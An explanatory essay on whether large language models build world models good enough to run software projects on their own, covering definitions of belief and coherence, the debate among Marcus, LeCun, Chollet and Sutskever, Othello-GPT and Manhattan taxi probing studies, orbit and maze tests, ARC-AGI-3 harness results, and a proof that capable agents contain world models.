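# Whether large language models can form world models good enough to run software projects and businesses on their own

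## What a world model is and what would show that an agent has one

A world model is information, inside an agent or available to it, that makes it possible to predict the results of the agent's possible actions. Engineers have long used such models in control systems and in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. Companies run large language models, the neural networks behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as agents that edit software, update records and deal with customers. This work changes the software or business the agent is working on, and an agent that cannot predict those changes may carry out every step competently and still leave the company worse off. Researchers disagree about whether language models contain the information needed to predict these changes, partly because they mean different things by "world model".

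### Two requests

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. To generate text, the trained model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one token and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text. Later training makes the model more likely to give answers that people prefer or that pass automatic checks, but it still generates them one token at a time.

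Suppose a programmer asks a large language model for a Python function that sorts a list. Textbooks and public code contain thousands of sorting functions. Whether the answer is correct depends only on the request, and the programmer can check the function in seconds and delete it if it is wrong.

Now suppose the programmer wants the company's payment system to allow partial refunds, without breaking anything that depends on it. The model can't do this in one reply, so it has to run as an agent, in a loop. It outputs an action, such as a command that searches the code. A program called the harness carries out the action and returns the result to the model as text, and the model outputs its next action. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick each action, which may be written down or, as here, mostly learned.

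The environment is everything the agent acts on and gets responses from: the code repository, the payments database, the card processor, and the programs in other departments that read the database. The state is the environment's full condition at one moment. The agent sees only observations, such as the fifty lines a search command returns. A transition is the change in state that an action causes.

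Suppose the old system marks each payment as refunded or not refunded, and the agent adds a field for the amount returned. In a repository the agent has never opened, the accounting department keeps a nightly job that writes off every payment marked as refunded. That job is hidden state. After the agent's change, when a customer gets back a tenth of a payment, the job writes off the whole payment, a side effect that isn't visible in the edited code. The feedback comes late, because the tests pass in the afternoon, the job runs overnight, and an accountant notices the error at the end of the month. By then some of the damage is irreversible, since the agent can restore the old code but can't recall money already sent. The goal was also only partly stated, because nobody specified what "anything that depends on it" covers or whether one customer may have two partial refunds.

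### Partial observability and belief

An environment is partially observable when the agent's observations do not reveal the whole state. The agent then has to act on a belief, its current estimate of the state, built from what it has observed so far. In the exact theory a belief assigns a probability b(s) to each possible state s. After an action a and an observation o, the new belief in a state s′ is

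b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum applies the world model's transition probabilities to the old belief to predict the next state. The factor in front gives more weight to states in which the new observation was likely, and the result is then scaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the agent starts with a 30% belief that some outside program reads the refund mark, then searches its own repository and finds none. If such programs are usually kept elsewhere, so that the search would miss an existing one 80% of the time, the belief falls only to about 26%. An agent that wrongly assumed the search would miss one only 10% of the time would drop to about 4% after the same empty result and go ahead.

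Language models do not work through this sum explicitly. Whatever belief an agent has lies in the text it has accumulated and in the activations, the internal numbers the network computes from that text. What the harness keeps therefore matters a great deal. Results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, show this clearly. An agent must work out each game's rules and goal by acting. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game once it could retain its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. No frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, found a similar gap for a newer model in September. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that, at one fixed effort setting, the same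 Astra network scored 54.8% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the harness also preserved its earlier reasoning.

### Coherent, usable, sufficient

In reinforcement learning, a world model is a function from a state and an action to the next state. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), adapts this definition to agents that work through text. A model M takes the state visible to the agent at step t and a candidate action, and returns a description of the predicted next state, ŝₜ₊₁ = M(sₜ, aₜ). The description may be a web page, a terminal's output or a user's reply. M may be the language model itself or a program it has written. Li and colleagues observe that many current agents remain largely reactive, going from observation to action without predicting the result. One of their examples is a coding agent that patches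 a file without simulating what the patch does at runtime.

Other writers use the term more loosely. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025) collects several definitions, most of which require an internal representation that captures causes in compressed form. It also summarises a scale proposed by Jacob Andreas of MIT, which rises from a look-up table of stored answers to a map, then an orrery (a clockwork solar system whose parts move as the planets do), and finally a simulator, which can also show what would happen if the sun were heavier. For the payment system, the map would be a diagram of which programs read which tables, and the orrery would follow an ordinary payment through its stages. The agent planning the refund change needs something nearer the simulator, at least for the parts its edit touches, because it is reasoning about a system that does not exist yet.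 Mitchell saw little evidence in 2025 that language models contain detailed models of the simulator kind.

A world model is coherent if its predictions agree with each other, which includes predicting the same things about a state however the agent reached it. The database ends up the same whether the agent first adds the new field or first renames the old mark, so a coherent model gives the same forecast for the nightly job either way. A coherent model could still be wrong, for example if all its predictions assume that accounting never reads the refund mark. A store of memorised answers might be right nine times in ten and still be incoherent, because the tenth answer contradicts the others.

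A world model is usable if the agent draws on it when choosing actions and gets better results because of it. A network might contain the fact that a nightly job exists and still output an edit that breaks the job.

A world model is sufficient for a task if an agent that chooses actions using the model's predictions can meet the standard required for the task. The model need not be complete. The refund agent can ignore the timestamps in the log files, but it must distinguish between any two states in which the right action differs, such as one where accounting reads the refund mark and one where it does not. Sufficiency depends on the required standard as much as on the environment. A model that foresees 95% of breakages may be sufficient for a prototype but far too unreliable for a system that moves money.

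### The case against

In mid-2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* that language models lack world models, which he defines as "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representations of some set of entities. His main example is chess. Any conventional chess program stores the position of every piece and updates it after each move. ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen cannot jump over a knight, then made that jump in a game. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher got OpenAI's o3 to make illegal moves after as few as four moves. Marcus argues that the openings go well because the training data contains so many of them, and that play deteriorates once the position has few precedents.

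The examples are good evidence that a language model can state a rule and still fail to apply it. They are weaker evidence that language models never form a world model of anything, since a system can track one environment badly and another well. Marcus concedes in a footnote that the next-state definition differs from his own and is closer to a mathematical function than to a physics engine, and he doubts that it is enough for human-level AI.

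Marcus has since partly changed his position. When GPT-6 Astra came out, he wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it was "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product now builds and manipulates symbolic world models, which he had urged on the field for nearly a decade. He said the key question was how robust this ability is, and he expected trouble in open-ended real-world tasks. By 13 November, in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), he was again stressing unreliability, this time citing studies of poor financial returns as evidence.

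In *AI and the limits of language* (August 2022), Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the philosopher Jacob Browning made a more sweeping argument. They claimed that words carry only a limited part of human knowledge, so a system that learns from words alone can never reach human understanding, however long it trains. LeCun was still critical on 1 April 2026, when he told an audience that language models are not the future of AI, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). But he said yes when asked in Gamble's interview *AI for the Real World* whether today's models are useful and have a market. The 2022 argument applies less directly to a coding agent than to a robot, because a repository and a terminal consist of text, and an agent that runs commands can observe the results itself.

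Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University takes a similar position. According to Mitchell (2025), he holds that language models succeed by "approximate retrieval" from a vast store of memorised training data.

François Chollet, who created the Keras programming library and the ARC-AGI benchmarks, has given the retrieval idea its most detailed form. His *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* (October 2023) compares a language model to a database of millions of small programs. A prompt acts as a search query, in which one part picks out a program, such as rewriting in a given style, and another part supplies the input. Because the database is continuous, it also yields blends of its programs, some of which work and some of which are nonsense. Chollet's chapter *Future of AI* in *Deep Learning with Python* applies this to a request much like the one above. A prompt asking how to sort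 a list in Python, in the voice of a pirate, first retrieves the sorting knowledge and then a program for pirate style. The chapter also gives the example of early ChatGPT, which was asked whether ten kilos of steel weigh more than one kilo of feathers and answered that they weigh the same, because the familiar trick question uses equal weights.

Chollet revised his view when OpenAI previewed o3 in December 2024. The model, which reasons at length before answering, scored 76% on the first ARC-AGI benchmark at about $200 a task, and 88% at over $20,000. The chapter calls these results the first signs of genuine fluid intelligence in an AI model, meaning the ability to recombine what it has learned to handle something new, but notes that o3 still failed tasks that people find easy. At the launch of ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, he still argued, as he had before, that models fail at unfamiliar games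 because they rely on memorisation and retrieval. To succeed, he told Fast Company Middle East in *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*, they would have to explore and build a causal model step by step.

Six months later, a language model did something very similar. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules, invented its own shorthand to track the state, and needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. So the claim that language models cannot build a world model of a new environment no longer holds in general. It is still unclear whether they can do this for much larger systems. Chollet had said in March that the games need only tiny causal models and a few minutes of learning, and that even a near-perfect score would not amount to human level. A payment system has far more hidden parts than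 a grid puzzle, and it cannot be restarted.

### The case for

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the best-known statement of the opposite view in 2023. Mitchell quotes him as saying that text is "a projection of the world", and that a network trained to predict it well learns a compressed, usable representation of that world. For example, public code and technical forums are full of commands followed by their output. A network that tracks how each command changed the files will predict the next output better than one that only matches phrases, so training favours internal machinery that does the tracking.

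Training also favours shortcuts that predict almost as well as a world model. Mitchell recalls an image classifier that learned to label skin lesions malignant when the photograph contained a ruler, because doctors had more often measured the dangerous ones. Sutskever's argument therefore gives a reason to expect world models where shortcuts don't predict well enough, but it doesn't guarantee one in any particular case. In a 2022 survey, before ChatGPT's release, researchers in the field split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense.

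*Can LLMs Acquire Human-Like World Models?* (June 2026), a paper from the University of Bucharest, offers a philosophical version of the defence. It argues that people ground their sentences in the world, and that language models acquire part of the human world model second-hand by learning from those sentences. People also learn much of what they know from others without checking it themselves. As evidence, the paper cites a study in which language models predicted the outcomes of neuroscience experiments with 81.4% accuracy, against 63.4% for human experts. The argument assumes that similar behaviour points to similar internal models, but a chess player who has memorised openings can play the same first ten moves as one who understands the position. The paper also grants that language models do not fully capture the consequences of their own actions, which an agent needs to do.

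Two other replies challenge the sceptics' standard. The physicist's essay *LLMs are world models* maintains that written language is itself a structured world, in which the text so far is the state and a prompt is an intervention. On that view, the useful question is which world a model covers. Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022) doubts that people have tidy world models either, and suggests that human thought is a mess of patterns that approximates one when it is working well. That is a fair answer to anyone who infers from a few absurd mistakes that a system has no world model at all, but the company with the wrong ledger still needs to know how often the approximation fails and whether anyone notices in time.

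### Four tests

Much of this argument is about a word. With the definitions above, it breaks up into four things that an experiment can check.

**Can facts about the state be read from the network?** Researchers usually test this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a fact from a network's internal activations. They feed the network many inputs for which they know the fact, such as whether a variable in a piece of code is empty at a certain line. For each input they record the activations as a list of numbers h, then fit weights w and a constant c so that σ(w·h + c) gives the probability that the fact holds, where σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. They then test the probe on new inputs. A probe this simple can't compute much, so high accuracy suggests that the information was already in the activations in an accessible form. It doesn't show that the network uses the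 information. To test that, researchers change the activations to encode a different fact and check whether the output changes to match, as they did with small networks trained on the board game Othello.

**Can the agent predict the results of actions?** The experimenter asks the agent to predict an action's outcome before the harness runs it, then compares the prediction with the result. Li and colleagues cite a study in which trained language models predicted the next state correctly about 99% of the time in two text games, one of household tasks and one of simple science. High accuracy alone does not show that an agent can foresee results. If 95% of edits pass their tests, an agent that always predicts success is right 95% of the time without identifying any of the edits that will fail. Errors also accumulate, so if an agent predicts each step with 99% accuracy, and its errors are independent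 and uncorrected, a 100-step forecast has about a 37% chance of containing no mistake. An agent that observes the environment after every step can correct its mistakes along the way, unless a step is irreversible.

**Do the predictions stay consistent when the situation changes?** This tests coherence and whether a model has learned the mechanism or only what it usually looks like. An experimenter can reach one state by two routes, rename every variable, or alter a single rule, then check whether the forecasts change only where they should. Early ChatGPT failed a small test of this kind, the steel and feathers question.

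To test whether better predictions cause better results, an experiment should improve or damage an agent's predictions, leave everything else alone, and measure how well the agent then does. Finding that a strong agent also forecasts accurately is weak evidence, because a more capable network would probably improve both. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close to this experiment. Its harness makes the language model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. With the harness, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35% with no change to its weights. But the harness also changed how the agent kept its history and revised its plans, and the team reran low-scoring games at a higher effort setting and kept the better score,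 so the whole gain can't be attributed to the rule-writing.

In software, the usual measure of results is a benchmark built from issues and tests. The best known, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. The agent gets the text of an issue and the repository as it stood before the fix. It edits the code, and the benchmark then runs tests that the agent has not seen. The agent's fix counts only if the tests that failed before the original fix now pass and the tests that already passed still do, which catches some kinds of breakage.

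This format measures whether the code works, not how the agent arrived at it. An agent may have passed by foreseeing the effect of its edit, remembering the published fix, or trying changes until its own tests passed. The format also leaves out most of what made the refund request hard. A fix could pass every hidden test and still set off the accounting department's write-offs, because the job that makes them is in another repository and does not run until two in the morning.

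## Othello and Manhattan taxi routes: small networks tested for an internal map

Nobody can list every state of a working payment system, so it is hard to check an agent's model of one. Researchers therefore use environments small enough to describe in full. They train a network from scratch on only sequences of moves or turns, then test whether it has formed an internal model of the board or map. The most influential of these studies used the board game Othello and the streets of Manhattan.

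### Recovering a board from a list of moves

Othello players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and every trapped disc then changes colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the discs' current colours, which a list of moves does not show.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to continue lists of Othello moves. Their network, Othello-GPT, has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc (the four centre squares are full from the start). It receives each game as a sequence of moves such as E3, D3, C5. The input doesn't indicate that the squares form a board, that C4 is next to B4,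 or that discs have colours. The team trained one copy on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 games from human tournaments.

On new games, the top-rated move from the network trained on random games was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the network trained on tournament games and 93.29% for an untrained one. To check for memorisation, the team trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still 0.02%, so it cannot have been simply reproducing whole memorised games.

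The team then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong in every layer, not much better than they did on an untrained network. Probes with an extra hidden layer got 1.7% wrong in the network's seventh layer, compared with 26.2% on an untrained network.

Melanie Mitchell was not impressed at first because, as she explains in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, a probe with a hidden layer may be powerful enough to compute the board position from a compressed record of the moves. If so, the probe's success would not show that the network itself represents the board. The poor result on the untrained network weakens this objection but does not remove it, since training might only make the network store the moves in a more organized form.

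Editing the activations gave stronger evidence. Li and colleagues took a partial game, chose one square, and changed the activations x step by step until the probe reported different contents there:

x ← x − α ∂L/∂x

Here L measures how far the probe's reading is from the board the researchers want, and α sets the size of each step. They repeated the edit in every layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers otherwise partly restored the original board. They compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed. Over 1,000 positions, the edited network averaged 0.12 errors, against 2.68 for the unedited predictions. Over another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, it averaged 0.06, against 2.59. Since no training game contains an unreachable position, the network could not have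 stored the right moves for it.

The linear probes had failed because of how the squares were labelled. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained probes to classify each square as mine, yours or empty, relative to the player whose turn it was. According to Mitchell, these linear probes reached 99.5% accuracy in the seventh layer. The relative code is efficient because the same rule for legal moves works for both players. Simple vector arithmetic on the activations could change the predicted moves. Mitchell and some collaborators tried to disprove the result and failed.

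Even very small networks learn something similar. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) found in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* that a network with one layer and one attention head (the component that brings in information from earlier tokens) picked legal moves about 95% of the time. A four-layer network with one head encoded the board about as well as the full-sized one.

### A board built from local rules

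These experiments established that Othello-GPT encodes the board and uses that encoding when predicting moves, but they left open how it computes the board. Mitchell recounts that in mid-2024, student researchers in a training programme run by Neel Nanda found that the network appears to combine many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. One neuron, for example, responds when a player has just taken A4 and discs occupy B4 and C4, and it pushes the network towards marking B4, C4 and D4 as "yours". Individual rules are sometimes wrong and some contradict each other, but their combined effect is almost always right.

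Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) checked this idea across whole layers in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. For each neuron they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board that predicts how strongly the neuron responds. In one late layer, trees at most four questions deep explained over 70% of the variation in 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The team then silenced the neurons that the trees tied to one pattern, such as a diagonal that makes a move to a certain square legal. For squares away from the centre, the probability of the move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions where that pattern made it legal, against 0.76% of the positions where a different pattern did. So the neurons do roughly what the trees predict, but other parts of the network must also contribute, because silencing these neurons usually did not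 eliminate the move.

Mitchell compares the result to Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the planets well by using many special cases. She points out that such rules could not easily adapt to a ten-by-ten board. That is a fair concern about transfer, but the network's predictions may still be coherent on the ordinary board, because a large enough set of local rules can yield the right position every time. An ordinary Othello program also checks each line of discs separately. Finding out whether the network's predictions agree with each other requires testing what it does after different sequences of moves.

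### Testing a map by its continuations

Vafa, Chen and colleagues devised such a test in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). It requires an environment that works as a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with finite sets of states and tokens and a rule that gives exactly one next state for each state and token. An illegal token leads to a permanent reject state, and a sequence is valid if it never reaches that state. In Othello, the tokens are squares and the states are board positions. On a street map, the tokens are compass directions, and a state consists of the car's current junction and its destination.

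A network can pass the most obvious test, whether its next token is legal, without tracking anything. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a Connect Four board with seven columns and 1,000 rows, on which two players drop discs until the board is full. A column becomes illegal only when it fills up, so a program that picks columns at random would choose a legal move in more than 99% of states.

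Their remedy comes from the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about formal languages. In an automaton without redundant states, two states q₁ and q₂ are the same exactly when the same continuations are valid from both. If they differ, some continuation is valid from one and not from the other, though it may be many tokens long. Vafa and colleagues define the boundary of q₁ against q₂ as the set of continuations that are valid from q₁ and invalid from q₂, but whose shorter beginnings are all valid from both.

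In a simple example, four junctions sit at the corners of a block. Two-way streets join them along the north, east and south sides, and a park wall closes the west side.

```
A ----- B
        |
        |
C ----- D
```

A car that starts at A and drives east, then south, arrives at D. So does a car that starts at C and drives east. If both have the same destination, they are now in the same state, and a network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations for both. If it accepts "north, west" for the car from A but not for the car from C, it has treated one junction as two different places, and this pair of routes scores 0. If the accepted continuations match, the pair scores 1. The *compression* score is the average over many pairs. It measures whether the network is consistent across routes, even if its map is wrong. A network that accepted an imaginary street running south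 from D after both routes would still score 1.

The *distinction* scores cover the opposite mistake, treating different places as one. Leaving the destination aside, the only legal turn at either A or C is east, so a test of the next turn can't show whether the network confuses them. A test of two turns can, because "east, south" leads from A to D but is impossible from C. Among continuations of up to five turns, the only other one on the boundary is "east, west, east, south". If the network wrongly accepts "east, south" from C as well but gets the longer one right, it has recovered half of the boundary, and its distinction recall is 0.5. Distinction precision is the share of continuations on the network's own boundary that really do separate the two junctions. If that boundary contains four continuations and only one is wrong, because it uses a street that doesn't exist, precision is 0.75.

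A route through a real city has too many possible continuations to check them all, so Vafa and colleagues checked a sample. They counted a turn as accepted if the network gave it a probability above 1%. To test compression, they generated 30 continuations of one route in a pair and checked whether the network also accepted every turn in them after the other route. If it rejected a single turn, the pair scored 0.

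### Manhattan from turn-by-turn directions

New York's taxi authority publishes where each ride begins and ends. Vafa and colleagues combined these records with a street graph of Manhattan that has 4,580 junctions and 9,846 street segments, and generated three sets of routes: shortest paths, shortest paths on maps with street lengths randomly altered to imitate traffic, and random walks. Each training sequence listed the origin, the destination and the compass directions, and the networks never saw a map.

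The networks produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time when given origins and destinations that were new to them. The network trained on shortest paths found the shortest path 97% of the time. A linear probe could usually identify the car's current junction from the activations. These networks had learned the map by the standards of the early Othello work.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Junction read by probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
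|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | about 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The new scores were much worse. The networks trained on shortest paths nearly always treated two routes to the same place differently, and often failed to tell different places apart. The random-walk network told places apart almost perfectly, but in half of the tests it still treated two routes to the same place differently. It scored 100% when the team compared only the next turn after each route, so its contradictions appear only in later turns.

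The team drew the map implied by a network's routes by keeping the real junctions in place and working through 6,400 generated trips. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a trip required it. The map for the random-walk network contained streets that leave a junction in one direction but lead in another, such as a "north-west" street running east, and others that would need flyovers. As a control, the team added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real Manhattan, so occasional errors alone did not explain the strange streets.

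To test how each network handled detours, the team let it plan a route but, with a fixed probability at each turn, replaced its choice with a random legal turn that still left a way to reach the destination. With 1% of turns replaced, the share of valid routes from the network trained on shortest paths fell from 99% to 69%. With 10% replaced, it fell to 8%. The network trained on random walks still produced 97% valid routes when half of all turns were replaced, and 74% when three-quarters were.

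That last result is a reason not to treat the compression score as a measure of usefulness. The score is very strict. If each of the 30 continuations runs for 50 turns, a network with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of contradicting itself at each turn will fail about 78% of its pairs. The random-walk network failed half the time but could still re-route a car through constant detours. In the terms used earlier, its model was not fully coherent but was sufficient for the task up to a high rate of disturbance.

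Training data seem to explain most of the gap between the networks. Shortest paths contain no wrong turns or recoveries from them, so a detour puts the network in a situation unlike anything in its training, whereas random walks include many odd positions. The random-walk network was also larger than the shortest-path network and had about 40 times as many training tokens, which could also explain part of the gap. But variety probably mattered more than volume, because the network trained on shortest paths with traffic was as large as the random-walk network and had 14 times as many tokens as the plain shortest-path network, yet did no better than the plain one under detours.

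The same team tested the two original Othello networks and found a similar split. The network trained on tournament games scored 0.00 on compression and completed only 5% of games legally when 10% of its moves were replaced. The network trained on random games completed 97% at the same replacement rate, and it scored 0.98 on compression, 0.99 on distinction precision and 1.00 on distinction recall. Singh and colleagues also found their local rules in networks trained on random games. So a collection of local rules can behave almost exactly like a single coherent model of the board, at least within the game it was trained on.

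### Planetary orbits

An agent often has to use what it has learned for a purpose that its training never rewarded. A later study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), tested this with planets. Johannes Kepler could predict orbits because he had found that they are ellipses. Isaac Newton explained them with a law of force that also covers falling apples and tides, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions (R² above 0.9999).

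They then trained the network a little further to predict the force acting on each planet. If it had learned something like Newton's mechanics, a few examples should have been enough for it to fill in the rest. Given 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, it predicted the others poorly. In a larger version of the test, the team trained the network on force magnitudes from thousands of simulated systems, then ran a program that searches for a short formula to fit the network's predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. A simple method given the true masses and positions recovered the right law from all five samples.

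Othello networks fell short in a similar way. When the researchers trained them on new questions about the game, the networks tended to give the same answers for different boards that allowed the same next moves. The original training had rewarded only legal moves. Still, earlier training on games raised a transformer's accuracy from 75% to 96% on the question of which colour had more discs on the board.

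The network failed to find Newton's law partly because of how the researchers had set it up. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token, so neighbouring positions began training with unrelated codes. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined the trained network and found that it had recovered the layout of space only roughly. In a simplified version of the task, they fed a transformer continuous coordinates and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. Linear probes recovered the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) when the network had access to 100 earlier positions, but recovered the gravitational force instead (R² of about 0.999) when it had access to only the last two.

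The same kind of network can learn Kepler's model or Newton's, depending on its input. The Keplerian version made better long-range predictions because a fit to many points is less sensitive to noise. Predictive accuracy alone would therefore have favoured the Keplerian model, which contains no law of force and would be of little use for predicting what happens when a second star passes by.

### From small networks to general models

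Othello-GPT has about 25 million parameters, and the largest taxi network had 1.5 billion. Each was trained on one kind of sequence and predicted the next token without writing out any reasoning. A general language model is trained on text about almost everything, including maps, Othello and Newton's laws, and it can write out its reasoning before answering. Poor scores for the small networks are therefore weak evidence about what a current model can do.

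Researchers have run similar tests on general models. In their 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues used puzzles about seating three people in three chairs. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement. But when the researchers gave it two sets of clues that allowed the same arrangements, its answers about which further clues were possible usually conflicted, and it scored 0.21 on compression. A single contradiction among five sampled clues was enough to fail. Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters had the best score, 0.53. These models are old now. In the 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the path of a planet and ten values of the force on it, without telling them that the values were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the values along the rest of the path were poor.

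General training does not necessarily help a model learn a narrow environment either. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) tested seven language models trained on Othello, including Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, all of them chose illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When they had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate was between 2.8% and 6.2%. Versions pretrained on language often did worse than versions trained only on Othello, especially when there were few training games.

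The most direct recent test, *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), gave four general models the same mazes in two text notations. One was a list of connections, such as "(0,0) connects to (0,1)". The other was a grid of characters, with a hash sign for a wall and a dot for an open cell. A model that builds an internal map from either notation should do about equally well with both. The figures below are for prompts that told the model to reason step by step, with 50 mazes of each size.

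| Model | 5×5, list | 5×5, grid | 9×9, list | 9×9, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 34% | 42% | 14% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78% | 26% | 24% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 74% | 30% | 24% | 10% |
| GPT-5-mini | 30% | 32% | 8% | 12% |

The performance of three of the four models depended heavily on the notation. GPT-5-mini's did not, but only because it did badly with both. The prompt also mattered, since Claude Haiku 4.5 solved none of the 5×5 mazes in either notation without the instruction to reason.

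Li, Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on methods tied to one representation and lack a robust spatial model. That conclusion seems right for these models on these prompts, but some of the evidence is less clear. Answers had to match a reference path exactly, although the mazes can have several routes, so the scoring may have marked some good answers wrong. The researchers also asked four questions about distances in one maze, the last of which repeated the first, and treated fresh calculation as a sign that the model had kept nothing. Gemini did recalculate, but Claude often referred back to its earlier analysis, and a model with a map could still work out an answer twice. The researchers did not look inside the models, and they grant that the models may encode the maze without using it consistently.

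All four were small or inexpensive models from 2025, and they had to answer in text without running any code. A coding agent given a character grid can write a short program that converts it into a list of connections and searches for the shortest path. GPT-6 Astra did something similar with the ARC-AGI-3 games. The weakness with grids may therefore matter little in practice if the agent recognises that it needs a better representation.

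An agent trained mostly on clean, successful edits resembles the network trained on shortest paths, and a half-finished migration left behind by another team is like a detour. The agent's record on ordinary issues is little help in predicting how well it will handle such a migration.

In Othello and the Manhattan taxi routes, the moves so far completely determine the current state, so a network that tracks them correctly needs no other information. Neither environment has the kind of hidden state that made the refund request hard.

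## A proof that capable general agents contain a model of their environment

The Othello and taxi studies looked for world models in particular networks, but a mathematical proof can cover every agent that performs well enough, however it works inside. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent can handle a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct how its environment responds to actions. This result limits an approach that the roboticist Rodney Brooks defended in 1991. He argued that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model, because an agent can keep looking at the world, which is "its own best model".

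### The environment, the goals and the agent

The environment in the proof has finitely many states and actions, and a fixed probability Pₛₛ′(a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. Some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state, has at least two actions, and always makes the same choice given the same history and goal. A world model here is an estimate of every transition probability with a limit on its error.

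Richens and colleagues write goals in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. Each sub-goal consists of a set of states and actions and whether the agent must reach that set now, at the next step, or eventually. "Eventually start the tests" is one sub-goal, and "at the next step, have them pass" is another. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, or several alternative sequences of which the agent needs to complete only one. In one of the paper's examples, a robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

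The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal ψ up to a depth n, its policy π must satisfy

P(ψ | π, s₀) ≥ (1 − δ) × max P(ψ | π′, s₀)

The left side is the probability that the agent achieves the goal from the starting state s₀. The maximum on the right is over all possible policies π′, and δ is the agent's maximum failure rate. With δ = 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 90% as often as the best possible policy. If the best policy achieves a goal in only 1% of attempts, the agent needs to achieve it in only 0.9%. The condition doesn't restrict how developers trained the agent or what it computes internally.

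### Reading a probability from choices

Suppose a test passes at random 30% of the time when run on a build server in a certain state. An observer who doesn't know this figure can work it out from a capable agent's choices.

The observer offers the agent two ways to succeed. If its first action is A, it must then run the test ten times and get at most k passes. If its first action is B, it must run the test ten times and get more than k. It has no deadline, and it has to return to the same server state before each run. Since it can always get back there eventually, its chance of success depends only on the 30%. Any particular order of r passes and 10 − r failures has probability 0.3ʳ × 0.7¹⁰⁻ʳ, and adding up the orders that count gives these figures:

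| k | At most k passes (A) | More than k passes (B) | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 97.2% | B |
| 1 | 14.9% | 85.1% | B |
| 2 | 38.3% | 61.7% | B |
| 3 | 65.0% | 35.0% | A |
| 4 | 85.0% | 15.0% | A |

As the observer raises k, the best agent switches from B to A at k = 3, and dividing 3 by 10 gives the 30%. An agent that acted as if the test passed half the time would switch at k = 5. The observer looks only at the agent's first action for each k and never has to watch a test run or ask the agent for a forecast. The observer can recover the whole transition function by repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state.

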